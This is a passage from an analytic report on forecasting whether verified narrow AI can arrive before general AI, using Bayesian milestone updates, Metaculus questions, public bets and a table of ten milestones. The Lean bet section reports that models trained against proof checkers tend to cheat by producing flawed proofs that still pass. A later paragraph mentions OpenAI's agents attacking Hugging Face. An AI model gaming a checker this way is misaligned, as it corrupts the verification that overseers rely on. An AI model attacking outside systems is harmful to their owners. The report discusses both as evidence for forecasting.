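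Finally, a milestone has to come early enough to inform decisions about the pathway. If verified controllers ran half of Europe's power grids, the pathway would clearly be under way, but it would be too late to decide whether to fund it. Earlier milestones usually provide weaker evidence. For example, a power company might sign a contract for a trial years before it depends on a verified controller, but it might also abandon the trial.

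A precise milestone may still be a poor predictor. The list includes self-driving cars on the reasoning that if engineers can't build a car that drives as well as a person everywhere, they probably can't build an AI agent that destroys the world. That reasoning looks weaker now that general models have improved greatly while driverless taxis still serve only certain cities.

### Updating from 4%

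Suppose the milestone is that a verified AI controller is in commercial use in critical infrastructure by the end of 2028. A forecaster gives this a probability of 0.5 if the pathway is under way and 0.1 otherwise. Of 1,000 imagined futures, the pathway is under way in 40, and the controller appears in 20 of those. It also appears in 96 of the other 960.

If the controller appears, 116 futures remain possible. The pathway is under way in 20 of them, so the forecast rises from 4% to about 17%. If the deadline passes without the controller, 884 futures remain possible. The pathway is under way in 20 of those too, so the forecast falls to about 2%.

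The possible rise is much bigger than the fall because the milestone has only an 11.6% chance of happening. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results must average 4%, so a forecaster who expects to become more confident whatever happens has made a mistake.

The forecast should also fall gradually before the deadline if no controller appears. If the controller is equally likely to appear at any time over two years, the forecast should be about 3.2% after one year without one.

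The size of the update depends heavily on how likely the milestone is without the pathway, which forecasters may give less thought. Power companies might buy verified controllers even if general AI arrives first. If that possibility raised the milestone's probability without the pathway from 0.1 to 0.3, the controller's appearance would raise the forecast to only 6.5%.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a regulator then accepts a machine-checked proof, and this milestone too has a probability of 0.5 with the pathway and 0.1 without it. If the two events were independent, the forecast would rise from 17% to 51%. But a working controller gives regulators a reason to look at proofs whether or not the pathway is under way. If that makes the probability of acceptance 0.8 with the pathway and 0.5 without it, the forecast rises only to 25%.

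### The Tool AI questions

The Metaculus questions for the Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario are an obvious source of milestones. The institute's *AI Pathways* describes a $5,000 prize for the eight people who wrote the most insightful comments on them. The contest ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open for forecasts until 2030. Paying for good arguments makes sense when some answers are years away, though it gives people little financial reason to forecast accurately.

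The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* closely matches the scenario, although its page doesn't mention Foresight. It resolves yes only if one of the three chief executives publicly commits to specific limits on the autonomy of their company's AI systems before 1 January 2027. In July 2026, 96 forecasters put the chance at 10%.

About 16 months before the deadline, an anonymous forecaster in Elite Predictors Journal's *Will the CEO of OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet Publicly Commit...* put the chance of a pledge at 35%. The forecaster gave four executives chances of 30%, 25%, 20% and 15%, combined them into a 64% chance that at least one would make a pledge, and cut this to 35% because the criteria were strict. This method treated the four decisions as independent, which they probably aren't. The 30% was for Demis Hassabis, who runs Google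 DeepMind and is not Alphabet's chief executive. Without him, the combined chance would have been 49%.

The 35% figure is one person's estimate and the 10% figure is a crowd's, so the difference doesn't show that opinion shifted. The crowd's figure seems more reasonable, given how few public pledges meet Elite Predictors Journal's criteria. A pledge must include concrete technical limits, oversight that others can verify, and explicit boundaries on what the AI may do by itself.

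AI companies made many other commitments and proposals in 2026, but none of them should count as milestones, because none limits what a company's AI may do without a person's approval. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed proposal within five weeks that summer, and that all three proposals included third-party testing. Semafor reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition, signed by 1,224 AI workers, for regulation to "pace the frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the petition asked governments to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the petition.

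The question's deadline is early enough to be useful, but people might disagree about the answer. For example, OpenAI's September pause on tool use was a specific limit on autonomy, and stricter than most pledges would be. But OpenAI announced it as a temporary response to an incident, not as a promise about how its systems would work in future. If the chief executive made such an announcement, careful readers could disagree about whether it qualified.

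The Metaculus question is also a weak test of the pathway. Metaculus lists "high-visibility incidents" among the factors that make a pledge more likely, and a company might respond to an incident with a pledge it later drops, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If the chance of a pledge is 20% with the pathway and 10% without it, a yes raises the 4% forecast for the pathway to 7.7% and a no lowers it to 3.6%.

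Another Metaculus question is easier to resolve but provides weaker evidence about the pathway. Eleven forecasters in June 2026 gave a 6% chance that employment in two groups of US knowledge-intensive industries would fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030. The question identifies the industries by their official codes, so people should have little trouble agreeing on the result. But general AI or an ordinary recession could cause such a fall. And if the chance of a fall is 3% with the pathway and 6% without it, seeing no fall, which is the likely outcome, would raise the probability of the pathway only from 4% to 4.1%.

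Forecasters can choose more informative questions by asking experts what would change their minds. To study whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, one research team interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, and wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their own forecasts. On average, the questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nobody seems to have done this for the narrow-first pathway, though it would probably take only a few weeks.

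### How an earlier tournament fared

Crowd forecasts about AI have a mixed record. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress, covering periods from six months to more than six years, and Metaculus ran them as a tournament with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

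| Subject of the questions | How the crowd did |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Expected too much |
| Number of research papers | Expected too much |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | Expected slightly too much, though this may be chance |

The crowd's average score was 0.70, only narrowly better than the zero it would have scored by treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average for all questions of this type on the site was 2.17. Forecasts were no better on questions with more forecasters or nearer dates. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually much too optimistic. The true value fell in the lowest tenth of its predicted range more often than anywhere between there and the middle.

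Prieto warns against reading too much into the pattern. One measure of computing power came from a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the leading machines didn't have the graphics chips that AI developers use. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the analysis.

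Still, if the difference between benchmarks and other milestones holds here, milestones such as "a model verifies 95% of a set of programs" will arrive sooner than forecasters expect, while those that need customers and regulators will arrive later. A forecaster who treats early benchmark results as a sign that deployment is on schedule will become too confident. The tournament's weaker questions also suggest that milestones should measure the outcome of interest directly. The number of power stations that rely on a verified controller would be a far better guide than the number of papers about such controllers.

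### Bets on a lock and on a proof checker

Two people who disagree about provable safety have made a public bet on it, with agreed terms and money at stake. The bet began with *Provably Safe AI*, a summary of a July 2024 discussion between Steve Omohundro and the researcher Ben Goldhaber. The summary lists 14 projects that could advance the field, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it.

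Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that most of the projects were too vague for him to have an opinion on, but that the lock captured the disagreement well. He predicted that nobody would attempt the lock, or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or when a lock-picker tried to open it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he quite likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

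Omohundro declined to bet, because he was arguing that the projects should happen and not that they would. Another participant in the discussion, apparently Goldhaber, accepted. They agreed these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified lock design with a proof against mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
- If the lock does exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, for example in an open challenge at a hacking conference. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds, and his opponent wins if credible attempts fail.
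- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the lock-pickers can study it in advance.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, both sides give half their stakes to charity.
- A member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong settles disputes.

Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000. Leaving aside the charity outcome, his opponent breaks even if the lock has about a 9% (1 in 11) chance of succeeding. The opponent later commented that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He didn't concede, since he was unsure how much AI might help. The first deadline is now weeks away.

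The bet does well on agreement and timing because it has dates, an arbiter and a physical object to test. Its main ambiguity is what counts as picking the lock. A commenter asked about a motorised device that looks like a key, probes the inside of the lock and adjusts its own shape. A proof that ignored such a device would be correct, but a burglar could still use the device to open the lock.

Success in the bet, though, would be stronger evidence about the pathway than failure. The lock contains no AI, but success would show that engineers can model a physical object well enough for a proof to hold up against determined attackers, which has been much harder than verifying software. If the chance of success were 0.15 with the pathway and 0.05 without it, success would raise the forecast from 4% to 11%. Failure would lower it only to 3.6%, because the most likely reason for failure is that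 nobody tried to build the lock.

In a newer and smaller wager, two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof in Lean will fool experts within a year, ending in the second half of 2027. The proof has to pass the automatic proof checker, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it, and nobody may notice the flaw for at least 48 hours.

The sceptic expects this because AI companies train models against Lean, and models trained this way tend to cheat. The other bettor also expects models to find bugs in Lean, but thinks experts have enough ways to inspect a suspicious proof. Somebody has already used a bug in Lean to "disprove" a famous conjecture, and reviewers easily saw that he was cheating. A win for the sceptic would directly weaken the verification assumption, because every proof in the pathway depends on a checker people can trust.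 Developers could respond by running each proof through several independently written checkers.

### Ten milestones

The table lists ten proposed milestones, with at least one for each assumption. Only the pledge and the arrival of general AI come from existing forecasting questions.

| Assumption | Milestone and threshold | Deadline | What each outcome would show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
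| Useful work | A system trained for one field beats every leading general model in an independent blind test of professional work with text, and still leads a year later | End of 2029 | Yes: specialised training can keep its advantage in such work. No: its advantage is probably limited to physical prediction and control | General models overtook an earlier specialist in contest programming; studies of medical tools disagree |
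| Verification | An AI controller with a proof or bound that outsiders have checked runs part of a paying customer's power, water or transport system for six months | End of 2028 | Yes: verification works outside pure software, and somebody will pay for it. No: it is late, or customers don't want it | ARIA lists grid balancing as an application but has begun with cybersecurity |
| Verification | A regulator or insurer accepts a machine-checked proof about an AI system in place of some of the usual tests | End of 2028 | Yes: proofs carry weight outside the companies that produce them. No: verified systems still face the full wait for approval | ARIA treats acceptance by outside parties as an open problem |
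| Verification | A full proof for a program of at least 10,000 lines takes less than 1.6 minutes of human work per line, a hundredth of the figure for seL4 | End of 2028 | Yes: large verified systems are affordable. No: engineers can verify only small, critical parts | In part of one operating system, an AI tool wrote 21% of the proof code |
| Safe combination | Two verified AI systems from different companies share a network for a year under a joint contract that outsiders have checked | End of 2029 | Yes: guarantees can survive outside a single company's product. No: they may remain limited to such products | Researchers have published the mathematics but not practical tools |
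| Safe combination, leading to safe general AI | A frontier model with the source code and six weeks fails to break the proven property of a verified system in public use | End of 2027 | Yes: some defences hold against a capable general model. No, if the model breaks in: the best safety argument for the pathway is weaker | Human attackers failed against DARPA's verified aircraft; red teams will attack ARIA's new projects |
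| Time | The doubling time of METR's time horizon exceeds 12 months, measured over a year of new models | End of 2027 | Yes: general AI is probably further away, but so are better proof-writing models. No: the race stays tight | Recent estimates are about 3.5 to 4.5 months |
| Time | Metaculus declares that the first general AI system, by its stricter definition, exists | End of 2029 | Yes: the pathway has failed, unless verified narrow systems are already in wide use. No: they still have a chance | In July, the median forecast was October 2032 |
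| Restraint | A binding law or treaty that covers the United States or China limits general AI and exempts narrow systems | End of 2028 | Yes: developers have a strong reason to choose narrow AI. No: restraint remains voluntary | The White House accord is voluntary and doesn't limit training |
| Restraint | The head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet commits to specific limits on AI autonomy | 1 January 2027 | Yes: weak evidence of a move towards tools. No: very little | The crowd's forecast was 10% in July |

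Several thresholds are set to exclude easier versions of the same event. Aviation rules have let formal proofs replace some tests of ordinary flight software for over a decade, so the regulator's milestone has to concern an AI system. Ammann explains that this is difficult because a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system under review, while the supplier may want to keep the design secret. She suggests adapting methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why.

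The threshold for verification effort is also hard to meet. At seL4's rate of about 2.6 hours a line, a program of 10,000 lines takes about 14 person-years to verify. At a hundredth of that effort, one person would need less than seven weeks. The controller has to run for six months because Ammann's scale runs from small examples to verified products that survive real-world change and attack, and a demonstration that lasts an afternoon would be much closer to the small examples.

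For general AI, the choice of definition matters more than the wording. When about 1,700 people had forecast "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, they expected it by June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. A forecaster who used that question would have a good chance of declaring the pathway refuted before 2029, possibly because of an AI's performance in an Atari game. The table therefore uses the stricter question.

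The next table shows how each milestone would move a 4% forecast. The probabilities are illustrative, and each row starts again from 4%.

| Milestone | Probability with the pathway | Probability without it | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised system leads for a year | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Verified controller in infrastructure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 17.2% | 2.3% |
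| Regulator or insurer accepts a proof | 0.5 | 0.15 | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Hundredfold cheaper proofs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Joint contract between two companies | 0.3 | 0.03 | 29.4% | 2.9% |
| Verified system survives a frontier model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| METR's doubling time exceeds a year | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| General AI exists by the end of 2029 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.6% | 5.7% |
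| Binding law exempts narrow systems | 0.2 | 0.04 | 17.2% | 3.4% |
| Chief executive's pledge | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.7% | 3.6% |

The joint contract would raise the forecast most, but it has only a 4% chance. The controller is more useful to watch, because its outcome should move the forecast by about three percentage points on average, compared with two for the joint contract and less than one for the pledge. General AI is the only milestone in the table whose arrival would lower the forecast.

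Much cheaper proofs would be a big technical achievement, but they would raise the forecast only to 5.9%. This is because they are fairly likely in any scenario where general models keep improving, including most of those where general AI arrives first.

### Misleading milestones

The same problem affects one of the most tempting milestones, a general model that writes a useful program and proves it correct. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, describes his team's attempt to do this for Signal, which he says will be the first formally verified messaging app if the attempt succeeds.

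Success would support the verification assumption but undercut the claim that narrow systems come first, because the model that did the work would be general and very capable. If a forecaster responded by raising the chance of verification from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowering the chance of enough time without restraint from 0.15 to 0.05, the result of the original calculation would still be 4.2%, because the two changes cancel out.

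Tegmark conjectures that the smarter a neural network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that people can extract in a checkable form. He presents this as a reason for hope about controlling superintelligence, and it may be one. But if the conjecture is true, the best verified narrow systems would come from the most general models, which would make it harder for narrow systems to arrive much earlier than general ones.

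The pathway requires narrow AI systems with verified properties. Proving properties of a messaging app such as Signal would advance verification methods and improve protection against attackers, but it would not produce such a system, because the app is ordinary software even if an AI wrote it. A better milestone would require the finished product to be an AI system that does one job and that a stated number of people depend on.

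A serious AI accident could be equally misleading. *Provably Safe AI* suggests that an attack on a power grid or the financial system would create huge demand for provably secure infrastructure, so supporters of such infrastructure should have plans ready. In 2024 the prediction site Manifold put the chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026 at 29%. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three months before that date, though whether the attack counts as a warning shot depends on the definition. The main responses were pauses in training and calls for a slower pace, not gatekeepers. A frightened power company might also ban all AI from its control room, including controllers with proofs.

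Missed deadlines can also mislead. *Provably Safe AI* offers a hopeful scenario in which, during 2025, groups adapt Meta's Llama 4 to generate verified software and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. That didn't happen on schedule, but the scenario depended on one company's model and an extremely fast timetable, so its failure is weak evidence against the pathway. ARIA stopped seeking new projects that would control physical systems, so if no verified grid controller exists by the end of 2028, the reason may be that funders moved elsewhere, not that engineers tried and failed.

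Hatfield-Dodds offered to make his bets conditional on a registered attempt, which suggests a way to distinguish failed attempts from a lack of attempts. A forecaster could ask whether a funded team will have a verified controller in service within three years of starting. If such teams kept failing, the verification assumption would look much less plausible. If no team ever started, that assumption would not be refuted, but the pathway would still fail because it depends on the systems being in use.
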